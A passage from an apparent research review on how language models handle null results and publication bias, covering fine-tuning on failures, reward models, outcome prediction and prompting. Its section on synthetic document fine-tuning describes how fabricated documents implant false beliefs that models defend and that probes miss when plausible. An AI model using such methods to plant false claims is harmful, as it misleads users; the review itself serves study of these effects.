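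Mistral-7B answered 60% of the test questions correctly before any fine-tuning. Training on all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding the wrong-answer copy raised it to 81%. Most of the improvement came between 64 and 256 examples. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 percentage points, whereas doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average.

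Plausible wrong answers worked best. Answers taken from other science questions helped less, and irrelevant phrases such as "is playing the piano" helped least, though even these brought accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers had hardly lowered the probability of tempting mistakes, and the copy trained on wrong answers made up for this.

Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have contained the right answers but made poor use of them. This limits what the method could do about publication bias. If nobody published a null result, the model probably never learned it, so the method couldn't bring it out.

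A wrong answer to a quiz question differs from a null result because it is a false statement that the model should learn to reject, while a null result is a true report that it should learn to expect. "The drug lowers blood pressure" could be a wrong answer only if someone already knew that the drug doesn't work, which an inconclusive trial can't establish. Each quiz question also has one right answer, so a high score shows that a model can rank the options but not that it knows how often effects are absent.

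### Real failures from computers and robots

Machine learning experiments are a convenient source of real failures because a computer can run hundreds of thousands of them and record every outcome. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) logged programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine learning competitions. Of the 497,056 programs in the training set, 52.3% crashed, 7.0% ran out of time and 40.7% finished cleanly. The researchers kept the failures because a model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on faulty programs, which are the ones an agent most needs to avoid.

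A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, was fine-tuned to read a program and a description of its data and predict what would happen when the program ran. The table compares this model with the better of two much larger models that were only prompted, and with the best of several methods that copied a record from the training data. The figures are percentages of correct predictions on 1,700 new programs.

| Prediction | MLE-World | Best prompted model | Best copied record |
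|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal output | 77.9 | 41.1 | 28.0 |
| Type of error, or none | 86.4 | 57.2 | 41.1 |
| Cause of a crash | 76.4 | 48.2 | 14.0 |
| Score, to within 5% | 78.1 | 18.6 | 55.6 |

Copying a record gives a fairly good estimate of the score but rarely reveals the cause of a crash, so the model seems to have learned something about why programs fail. But much of this knowledge was specific to the 17 competitions. On three competitions left out of training, MLE-World predicted 53.3% of outputs correctly and the best prompted model 42.1%, so its lead fell from 37 points to 11.

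The number of examples mattered less than whether the cause of failure was visible in the program. Syntax errors made up only 8.2% of the crashes in training, yet MLE-World predicted every one in the test, because they can be read from the code. It was worst at predicting timeouts, since it had to estimate running time from model and data size. A model trained on laboratory failures would probably have the same trouble with contaminated samples, which don't show up in a written protocol.

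The predictions helped an AI agent choose which programs to run. With the best of five ways of using them, the agent's average position on the competition leaderboards rose from the 45th percentile to the 52nd.

Most of the failures in MLE-World aren't null results. A program that crashes doesn't show whether the idea behind it was good, so it belongs with the flawed methods that Lee calls Type A. A program that runs properly but scores no better than the previous version is closer to a null result. The logs should contain many of these, because agents often made a single change to a working program. But a prediction accurate only to within 5% can't show whether a small change helped.

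Ko and colleagues also left out of the training set five competitions on which their agents rarely made progress. On four of them, between 2.3% and 11.6% of runs finished cleanly and produced an entry, compared with 38.6% on the 17 competitions they kept. Excluding them was sensible for building a useful agent, but it means that even a dataset made mostly of failures can omit the problems where failure is most common.

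In high-throughput experimentation, robots can run thousands of tiny chemical reactions side by side. Sadowski, Sztukiewicz and colleagues, in *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction*, ran 200,000 reactions of three common types and trained models on the results. Depending on the reaction type, the models ranked a successful reaction above a failed one between 70% and 86% of the time. For one type, a model and PhD-level chemists each picked out promising reactions. When the picks covered half of the reactions that worked, 87.1% of the model's picks were successes, compared with 60.8% of the chemists'.

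Data on real failures still contain errors. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* notes that high-throughput sets contain more low yields than patents do, partly because chemists test combinations systematically. Low yields also occur because robots can dispense the wrong amount when handling the small volumes used, so some recorded failures would have worked in an ordinary flask.

The failure rate also depends on who chose the reactions. In the varied set that Boser and colleagues used, more than 71% of reactions had yields of 20% or less. In the private notebooks of Johnson & Johnson's chemists, which *ReacLLaMA* (2024) describes, about 26% of the 1.7 million labelled reactions failed. Part of the difference is that a yield of 5% or more counted as a success in the notebook data. The rest is probably because drug chemists are trying to make a particular molecule and choose methods they expect to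 work. A model trained on the varied set would learn that most reactions fail, and would predict too many failures among the reactions a drug chemist is likely to try.

### How firmly models learn invented claims

In fields like psychology and medicine, a developer may be tempted to invent null results, because a computer can't quickly run thousands of trials of depression treatments, for example. Experiments with false facts suggest that models would learn the invented results well.

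In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied synthetic document fine-tuning. They had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model used the false claim in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven. In most cases it also defended the claim over several rounds of argument, and thinking for longer did not correct the error.

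The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also found that patterns in the model's internal activity separated most of the implanted falsehoods from truths, but not the most plausible ones.

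An invented null result would usually be plausible. A report that some drug did not lower blood pressure contradicts nothing a model is sure of, so a model would probably learn a false one firmly. The false belief would also be hard to undo later. When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should rely on common sense, belief in the false claims fell only slightly.

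*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, to implant a single claim this way. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text left weaker traces inside the model, but also affected how well the training implanted the claim. At 20 million tokens each, 150 invented null results would take 3 billion tokens, about as much text as all the medical and social science abstracts in which Bao and colleagues found a statement of no effect or difference.

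Training on many invented null results could also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models fine-tuned on one false fact became worse at distinguishing real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river. They also trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in the prompt each time. When they put a new false fact in the prompt, the model treated it as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. This model mostly kept its ability to distinguish real things from invented ones, but gave up the false facts more easily when challenged.

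### A null for a real effect and a null for a spurious one

Two claims can illustrate what a model learns from invented null results. The model initially assigns each a 90% probability of being true. The first is that messages to parents raise children's test scores, which Bergman and Chowanajin's trials support. The second is the ego-depletion theory of self-control, which we assume is false for this example.

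For each of two claimed effects, a generator writes reports of large studies that found no effect. Each imaginary study has 71% power, so it would miss a real effect 29% of the time. If there were no effect, it would find nothing 95% of the time. A model that takes a report at face value should multiply its odds of an effect by 0.29/0.95, or about 0.31. The table shows the model's probability for each claim and the Brier score over the two, where lower is better.

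| Invented nulls per claim | Messages to parents (real) | Ego depletion (assumed absent) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 0.41 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 0.48 |

The model learns the same thing from both sets of reports and never distinguishes the real effect from the absent one, because nothing in the text shows that one set is wrong. Adding two null reports per claim improves the Brier score, but only by bringing both forecasts close to 50%, which is how often the two claims are true. Adding five makes the score worse than it was at the start.

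The synthetic reports may also teach the model that studies in general often find no effect. This lesson doesn't depend on whether the individual null results are true, and it may be correct in a field with strong publication bias. A developer who wanted to teach only this lesson could write null results about imaginary treatments, which wouldn't deny any real effect. But the base-rate correction also lowers a model's forecasts in general, without invented results.

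### Whether a generator can know what is absent

The main objection to synthetic nulls is that the generator was trained on the same skewed record as the model it is supposed to correct. Bao and colleagues found that models rarely propose a null and, when they do, show little agreement with scientists about where it belongs.

The objection is right about the overall rate of failure, which a developer would have to take from another source, such as Registered Reports. It is too strong if it means that the generator has no information about which effects are absent. In the biology benchmark by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about 75% of the time after seeing the results of related experiments. Suppose half the hypotheses in a set are true, and the model's scores for true and false hypotheses follow bell curves of equal width. If it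 wrote nulls for the lower-scoring half of the set, about 68% of them would be correct, rising to about 86% if it wrote them only for the lowest-scoring tenth.

A cautious generator can be fairly accurate, but it writes null results mainly for hypotheses to which it already assigns a low probability. If the model being trained assigns similar probabilities, these null results teach it little, just as obviously wrong answers do. The most valuable null results would be for effects that the literature supports but that aren't real, and the generator is most likely to be wrong about those effects. It could write a correct null result for ego depletion because researchers have published a prominent failed replication. If that replication had gone unpublished, the generator would probably have written another success.

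Rules and experiments avoid this problem to the extent that they add information from outside the record. A physical law can rule out a reaction that nobody has tried, and a robotic experiment can show that a promising one fails. A rule that labels everything unreported as a failure adds much less, because it depends on what chemists chose to publish. A small amount of real data may also help a lot. In the 2022 chemistry experiments, a few thousand varied examples greatly reduced prediction errors, and *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* concludes that a small number of failures or near-failures can be worth more than 100,000 similar reactions.

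None of these studies trained a language model on synthetic nulls and then checked its forecasts of real research. Lee proposes a test that could be adapted for this. Researchers would hide the results of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and ask models how likely each trial was to succeed. A developer could run the test before and after adding synthetic nulls, using trials that finished after the model's training data ended. Lower forecasts alone wouldn't show that the nulls had worked, because false nulls would lower forecasts too. The model would also have to get better at distinguishing successful trials from failed ones.

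## Fine-tuning on successes and failures

A developer with records of what worked and what didn't can fine-tune a model on them. Real outcomes can contradict the model's expectations, so they avoid the main weakness of invented null results. The training method determines how failed experiments are used.

### How a failure enters the training

In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads a prompt and learns to reproduce a given answer. The loss on each example is

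−log P(answer | prompt)

so training makes that answer more likely. A failed experiment fits this format if the answer is a verdict, such as "no detectable effect". It doesn't fit if the answer has to be something that works, such as the product of a chemical reaction. A reaction that gave no product leaves the model nothing to copy.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a failure becomes the worse answer of a pair. In a popular version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss is

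−log σ(β[log(P(better)/P₀(better)) − log(P(worse)/P₀(worse))])

P is the model's current probability for an answer, P₀ is its probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on how P/P₀ for the better answer compares with P/P₀ for the worse one. Suppose a model initially gives each answer a probability of 20%. If training lowers the better answer to 10% and the worse one to 1%, the loss falls, even though the better answer has become less likely. Preference training can therefore teach a model that one treatment is more promising than another without teaching it how often treatments work.

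In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model, a separate model trained to tell good answers from bad ones. Failures help train the reward model, so the main model doesn't have to copy them.

Any of these methods can improve a model's forecasts by teaching it the base rate, without teaching it which details are associated with success. The comparisons with base models showed that post-training can already make a model propose far fewer nulls, so a change in how often it predicts "no effect" overall is weak evidence that it has learned anything about particular effects. A tuned model should at least beat a constant forecast, and preferably also a simple regression fitted to the same records.

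### Chemistry with few successes

In the best-known experiment on training with failures, *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a language model that predicts a reaction's product from a text list of its ingredients. The model was trained on about 396,000 reactions from US patents and predicted the right product for 59% of the patent reactions held back for testing.

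Toniato and colleagues distinguish reactions that give an unexpected product from reactions in which the intended product never appears, often because the ingredients hardly react. They consider unexpected products especially valuable because these show where a model's predictions start to fail.

Their first dataset covers reactions that attach a halogen atom, such as bromine, to a ring in a molecule. The difficulty is predicting where on the ring it will attach. The dataset contained no failed reactions, so the researchers created artificial ones by moving the halogen to a wrong position. This rule for creating failures is unusually reliable because the dataset already lists the correct positions.

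The researchers had 748 of these failures. They paired them with either 220 successes or only 22, and compared ordinary fine-tuning on the successes with reinforcement learning on both. The reinforcement learning worked as follows:

1. A second language model turns each reaction into a list of numbers. At first, the right and wrong products of the same reaction had very similar numbers. The researchers trained this model on other successes and failures based on patents, which moved the two groups apart.
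2. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that looks for the widest gap between two groups, learns a boundary between successes and failures.
3. The patent-trained model proposes products, and the classifier judges whether each looks like a success.
4. An update makes the products that pass more likely and the others less likely. The original model serves as a reference, which in this kind of training normally keeps the tuned model from drifting too far.

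The table shows how often each model named the right product for reactions that worked, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Training | 22 successes | 220 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successes | 54.91% | 68.48% |
| Reinforcement learning on successes and failures | 58.55% | 63.15% |

Fine-tuning on 22 successes did not improve the model's score, which was 54.91% both before and after. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 percentage points, or about six more correct answers out of 164 test reactions. The results varied by one or two points between splits, and the classifier was right only 64% of the time on the worst split.

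With 220 successes, fine-tuning scored 5.3 points higher than reinforcement learning, without using any failures. The 198 extra successes raised its accuracy by 13.6 points, nearly four times the gain from reinforcement learning with 22 successes and all 748 failures.

The comparison also does not isolate the value of the failures, because the reinforcement learning runs used a different training method and a classifier that had seen additional patent data. Isolating it would require running the same procedure with fewer failures, or with random wrong products in their place.

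Toniato and colleagues then used data from real high-throughput experiments, counting any yield above 1% as a success. Because these reactions were so unlike those in the patents, the researchers fine-tuned the model on them first and then applied reinforcement learning. With a tenth of the successes, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4% on the data they used to choose settings. On the separate test data, which give a fairer comparison, the model's top ten suggestions included the right product 44.1% of the time, up from 42.7%. With all the successes, accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.1%. These gains are small but consistent, and suggest that the two methods work better in sequence than as alternatives.

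Only 22 of the 770 examples in the main experiment, about 3%, were successes. In ordinary psychology papers, null results are the scarce ones, at about 4%. So the experiment shows that plentiful failures can make up for a shortage of successes, but a model trained on the literature is short of failures. A classifier might also learn a boundary from 748 successes and 22 failures, but nobody has tested that here, and fine-tuning on successes alone did best when successes were plentiful.

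The result is most relevant to laboratories that have kept records of their own failed experiments. Mara Graziani, who led the study, says in IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate* that chemists already accept that negative data is valuable but have few places to publish it.

A more basic reason not to treat this experiment as a cure for publication bias is that every accuracy figure was calculated only from reactions that worked. The model got better at choosing between possible successes, which is useful, but it didn't learn to predict that a reaction would fail. It always writes a product, and the researchers didn't test whether it could recognise a reaction that would give none.

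### Learning from participants' answers

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a much larger collection of outcomes from social science. It contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 TESS experiments. Each record describes the participant, what they read, the question, and their answer.

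The TESS studies should have little publication bias, because TESS accepts studies before anyone knows their results. They probably include null results that never reached a journal. Kolluri and colleagues started with 321 studies and lost 111, often because their software couldn't process the files, a problem with no obvious connection to the findings. In the training data, a null result is a few thousand answers that look much the same in the treatment and control groups.

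The researchers fine-tuned two open models and tested them on studies, conditions and questions left out of training. Their main measure, the Wasserstein distance, is how far the predicted answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, would have to move to match the human ones, so lower is better. For comparison, they measured the same distance for answers spread evenly over the scale and for random resamples of the human data.

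| Left out of training | Model | Before tuning | Best after tuning | Even spread | Resampled human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole studies | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.203 | 0.125 |
| Some conditions | Llama 3 8B | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| Some questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |

On new studies, the tuned Qwen model's answers were 26% closer to the human answers than before tuning, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. The improvement was much larger when the model had been trained on other parts of the same study. Kolluri and colleagues also held out some participants for testing. With DPO, training on 10% of a study's participants raised accuracy on individual answers from 71% to 75%, and more data added little.

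Before tuning, neither model beat an even spread of answers, so both had a lot to learn about how people use rating scales. Learning this is useful, but it isn't the same as learning treatment effects. Suppose a treatment raises every answer by 0.2 on a seven-point scale. A model that ignores the treatment and copies the control group is off by only 0.2/6, or about 0.033, which is roughly half the best distance in the table. A model that has seen the control group's answers can therefore score very well on a new condition by predicting no effect.

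Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the tuned models have learned how changing a condition changes the answers. Their measure can't establish this, and models that match human answers better might even estimate effects less accurately. Li and Ji found that choosing prompts to make simulated people more realistic made the estimated treatment effects less accurate.

### The vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, December 2026) measured the effects directly, using two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination and checked official records to see who got vaccinated. The Swedish trial offered one group 200 kronor, about $24. In the Ghanaian trial, villagers watched short videos, some of which offered a smaller or larger cash payment.

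The researchers set aside 20% of each trial as a pilot sample and tested forecasts on another 60%. They tested each of four open models as released, after tuning on related studies, after tuning on the pilot, and after tuning on both, with the related studies first. The table gives the estimated effect on vaccination in percentage points, with the range across models. The results for released models also include GPT-4o.

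| Source of the estimate | Sweden, payment | Ghana, low cash | Ghana, high cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out participants | 4.7 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Pilot sample | 2.6 | 22.4 | −6.9 |
| Models as released | 0.2 to 8.4 | −39.2 to 11.2 | −36.1 to 9.5 |
| Tuned on related studies | −5.0 to 45.1 | −13.0 to 13.5 | −14.8 to 11.3 |
| Tuned on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 | 1.8 to 6.6 | −5.4 to 3.4 |
| Tuned on related studies, then the pilot | 0.9 to 4.1 | 3.5 to 10.7 | −1.6 to 5.3 |

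Tuning on the pilot brought most of the predicted vaccination rates within sampling error of the real ones. But the estimated effects followed the pilot, including its chance errors. In Sweden the pilot understated the effect of the payment, and so did every model tuned on it alone. In Ghana the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each video, so differences between villages obscured the effects. The models learned the vaccination rate of each named village, which did little to help them predict the rates in other villages.

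A model that had learned only to predict no effect would have done about as well as the models tuned on the pilot alone. Across the five Swedish comparisons, the tuned models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of no effect for every treatment. In Ghana, their errors ranged from 6.1 to 13.3 points, compared with 10.2 for a forecast of no effect.

Models tuned on related studies learned little beyond the overall vaccination rate in those studies, which was 30%, and tended to predict something near it for every country. Batistoni and colleagues also fitted ordinary regressions to the same training data. In 72 comparisons with these regressions, covering effects, vaccination rates and individual predictions, the language model was more accurate once and less accurate 26 times, with no clear difference in the rest.

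These trials can't prove that the tuned models learned nothing about the effects, because only two of the eight real effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, and chance alone could produce errors as large as the models made. The models' estimates also closely followed the pilot's mistakes, which is stronger evidence that they learned nothing about the effects.

The corpus also gave the models little chance to learn about effects. It had 87,680 records but only eight experiments, and even an experiment with 10,000 participants gives only one estimate of each treatment's effect. Only two of its cash incentives had data on actual behaviour. One raised vaccination by a single point, and a labelling error distorted the data for the other. Batistoni and colleagues suggest training on a corpus organised around effects, in which each item describes a treatment, its setting and the measured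 result.

### Predicting which research idea works

Research on AI methods already has training data of roughly that kind. Wen, Si and colleagues (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked a model to predict which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a program that searched earlier papers. Its accuracy on 1,585 later pairs rose from about 52% to 77%.

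One idea wins in each pair, so learning that ideas usually fail doesn't help a model pick the winner. The improvement must come from something about the ideas or how the papers describe them. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning on outcomes can improve discrimination, but it doesn't show whether fine-tuning improves calibration.

Wen and colleagues report that models without fine-tuning did no better than chance, but whether this is true depends on how chance is defined. They showed each pair of ideas in both orders and marked the answer wrong if the model's choice changed with the order. A model that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, while one that guessed once and gave the same answer in both orders would score 50%. An untuned model that scored 52% may therefore have some ability to compare the ideas but be inconsistent, and some of the gain from fine-tuning may come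 from greater consistency.

The system also beat human experts on 45 pairs about language models, getting 64.4% right compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five researchers. On 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, it got 21 right (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The unpublished ideas matter most because the training labels came from published papers. Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones, so a model could learn to pick whichever idea looks like the paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts and found that the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't lead the system to choose it. They also used a language model to suggest 289 other features that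 might affect the system's choices. On average, accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't, so the system relies partly, but not entirely, on what winning ideas tend to look like.

A follow-up by Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained much smaller models, using 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards for language tasks. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, it compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions. Both studies counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the same answer whichever idea came first.

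| Model | Language tasks | Other fields, recent papers | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Best reinforcement learning result | 72.7% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untuned | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

Supervised fine-tuning did best on the kind of problem used in training, and reinforcement learning did slightly better on other kinds. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, both performed close to untuned GPT-5. Much of what the small model learned was specific to language tasks, just as MLE-World lost most of its lead on new competitions. The recent papers also guard against models remembering published results, which could have helped models on the older leaderboards.

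Reinforcement learning didn't reliably produce good explanations. The version that did best on new data gave shorter reasoning as training went on, and it sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" even when the description contained no dates.

Without fine-tuning, current models do much better than the near-chance results of 2025 would suggest, at least on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine learning programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from each program and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right 82% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 76%, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, 69%. This task is easier than comparing two summaries of research ideas, because the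 models had the code and the starting score.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that every model underestimates how much a change will matter. For Opus 5.5, the line that predicts forecasts from results has a slope of 0.61 and an R² of 0.49, meaning that the results explain about half of the variation in the forecasts. But a line drawn in that direction is too flat for any imperfect forecaster. The slope of the line that predicts results from forecasts is R² divided by the first slope:

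0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

Opus 5.5's predictions are therefore slightly too large when read as forecasts, like the economics forecasts that Vivalt collected. The fitted lines for all five models also pass close to zero, so there is no sign of a general tendency to predict that changes will help.

A developer with good records of past experiments may not need to fine-tune. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the results of earlier experiments into the prompt and left the weights unchanged. Across five sets of AI experiments, the average correlation between Claude Opus 5's ranking of new experiments and the true ranking rose from 0.51 to 0.77. In one set, the weakest of 13 models with the records beat the strongest without them. The method is simple, but the experiments behind these records took about 172,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

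Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward model to train other models to propose better research ideas. That could improve the ideas, but those models would also learn to imitate the winners in published comparisons. Whole lines of research that failed and never became papers would still be missing from the training data.

### Training on scientists' ratings

Most sciences have no quick way to find out which hypothesis is right, so expert opinion is a tempting substitute. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model on the ratings that scientists gave to AI-generated hypotheses. They turned the ratings into pairs, each containing two hypotheses that the same scientist had scored. The model gives each hypothesis a score s, and the usual loss for this kind of training is

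−log σ(s(preferred) − s(other) − m)

Here the margin m grows with the gap between the scientist's two ratings, so training pushes the scores further apart when the preference is strong.

In biology, the model agreed with the scientist on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for the probability of being true. In social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. Guessing would give 50%, and the best existing reward model scored between 49% and 55%.

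Bao and colleagues point out that their model also exceeds the 61% agreement they found between independent reviewers of conference papers. The comparison is loose because the reviewers judged whole papers, largely in computer science, while the reward model judged short hypotheses in other fields. The ratings also measured experts' opinions rather than the results of experiments, so they don't show whether the model can predict those results.

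The ratings could also introduce the experts' biases. When the scientists said which hypotheses they would pursue, the rated probability of being true mattered more than twice as much as novelty. The reward model learned from the ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability, not from the scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis, so it doesn't directly copy their preference for safe ideas. But a developer who rewarded probability and ignored novelty would bring that preference back.

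The probability ratings themselves have a less obvious bias. Scientists rated a hypothesis as more probable and more feasible, but less novel, when it resembled the one in their own paper. Fewer than 1% of those papers proposed a null, a hypothesis that the expected effect is absent. Because a null contradicts what most of these scientists had proposed, they might well rate it as improbable. Some would be right, since they often have evidence that a model lacks, but they also base their sense of what is probable partly on a literature that leaves out failures.

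The reward model had few nulls to learn from, because the hypotheses came from language models, which almost never proposed any. Its scores for nulls are therefore largely guesswork. A hypothesis generator trained with it would probably favour plausible positive ideas, though nobody has tested this.

Training on pairs also discards the absolute level of the ratings. Adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the reward model learns which of two ideas a scientist prefers but not whether either is good. Bao and colleagues criticise AI judges for rarely rejecting an idea, but their own model could not reject one without a separately chosen cutoff. They acknowledge that their model reflects current taste and will need updating as fields change.

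Researchers could use Registered Reports to test whether the reward model is biased against nulls. They could write a null version of each hypothesis, have the model score both versions, and check how often the version that the data supported scored higher.

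## Instructions, stated base rates and supplied evidence

Upsampling, synthetic counterexamples and fine-tuning all change a model's weights, which most people who use a model can't do. They can still control the text the model receives before it answers. A developer can put standing instructions in the system prompt, and a user can add a request, a base rate or a set of documents to a single question.

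Instructions, stated base rates and supplied evidence give a model quite different things, though people tend to call them all "prompting". Suppose a psychologist asks a model how likely an experiment is to support its main hypothesis, and the model would normally answer 90%.

| Intervention | Sample wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about bias | "Published research overstates how often experiments succeed. Correct for this." | A direction |
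| Request to consider the null | "Before you answer, give the best reason to expect no effect here." | An alternative to weigh |
| Stated base rate | "In psychology's Registered Reports, about 44% of main hypotheses found support." | A starting number |
| Retrieved null results | "Here are three studies of this treatment that found no effect, with sample sizes and margins of error." | Facts about the case |

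A warning about publication bias doesn't specify how far the model should lower its answer, so lowering it to 80% or to 20% would follow the instruction. Asking for the case for a null result makes the model write an argument it might have skipped, but the argument needn't change the forecast. A stated base rate gives the model a starting point but doesn't help it judge whether this experiment is better or worse than average. Only the retrieved studies give the model new information about the treatment.

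### Warnings and encouragement

Cho and Koshiyama tested a warning on one model, GPT-5.4. They began the system prompt by stating that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told the model to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0, a drop they report as 3.6 points. They describe this as about a third of the model's bias, which was +10.0 on Skew, their measure of how far a model's estimates for success and failure together exceed 100%.

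The comparison is hard to interpret, because a model that followed the warning perfectly would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure. If it moved both by 3.6 points, its Skew would still be +10.0. If the 3.6 points are instead an average fall across both kinds of question, the sum of the two estimates fell by 7.2 points and Skew dropped to +2.8, removing nearly three quarters of the bias. "A third" is right only if estimates of success fell and estimates of failure did not change. Cho and Koshiyama report the change in the average estimate but not the change in Skew.

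GPT-5.4 changed its answers in response to the warning, but the scenarios have no true answers, so it is impossible to tell whether the changes were improvements. A warning can also be unsuitable for the model that receives it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 already gave low estimates of success, and the same warning would presumably have lowered them further.

Facts about the case changed estimates much more than a general warning about optimism did. Cho and Koshiyama added one sentence to each scenario, for example that a company's founder had ten years of experience in the industry, or had never run a start-up. A favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10 points, two to three times as much as the warning did. A sensible forecaster should respond to details in this way, but it gives whoever selects them a lot of influence over the forecast.

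Bao and colleagues studied models that rate hypotheses on a nine-point scale. The models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle, so the researchers told them to give a 1 or a 9 when an idea was clearly poor or excellent. This raised the standard deviation of the ratings by only 0.33 points. The researchers also gave the models a persona by presenting the scientist's own hypotheses as the model's point of view. This helped a little in most settings but made no significant difference for the model with web access, and agreement with the scientists remained weak.

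Asking the judges to compare two hypotheses directly, instead of rating each one, worked better. Their agreement with scientists about novelty rose from 30% to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 41% to 55% for DeepSeek R1, and from 43% to 61% for OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research. Part of the rise probably comes from removing ties, because equal ratings leave no winner. The judges' choices also changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

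Bao and colleagues conclude that prompting models to say "no" more often is unlikely to be enough. They base this on the test with extreme scores, which concerned how widely a judge spreads its ratings. That test is weak evidence about whether instructions could get a model to propose more nulls or make better forecasts.

### Asking for accuracy

An instruction can also make the problem worse. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for summaries that claimed more than the research supported. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the example of "The treatment was effective in this study" becoming "The treatment is effective".

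Even when the researchers explicitly asked for accuracy, most of the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, models were twice as likely to overgeneralise after a request for accuracy as after a request for a simple summary. The cause is unclear, but one guess is that models associate accuracy with the confident, timeless style of a textbook.

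Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a summary containing broad generalisations were nearly five times as high for the models as for human writers (odds ratio 4.85). The ratio of frequencies is smaller. If people overgeneralised in 20% of summaries, for instance, the models would do so in about 55%, or 2.7 times as often.

The result about accuracy prompts may not generalize. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* notes that the study tried only a few types of prompt and used mostly medical research. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have repeated the prompt comparison on newer ones. A related paper by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), *Generics in science communication*, addresses a different question, which is how laypeople, scientists and models interpret sweeping statements such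 as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

Overgeneralising differs from publication bias because it can also stretch a null result, turning "we found no effect in this trial" into "the drug doesn't work". But a summary that drops the limits of a positive finding makes the published record look even stronger than it is. Someone who wants a balanced summary might do better to ask for details such as the population studied and every outcome that showed no significant change. A reader can check those against the paper, whereas "be accurate" doesn't specify what accuracy requires. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

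### Asking for a null

Models can write null hypotheses when asked, but they rarely propose them on their own. To train their classifier, Bao and colleagues explicitly asked OpenAI's o3-mini for null hypotheses, and it wrote 1,000. Two people checked 100 of them and agreed that all were null. When the prompt simply asked for hypotheses, the same model proposed a null for only one paper in 10,000.

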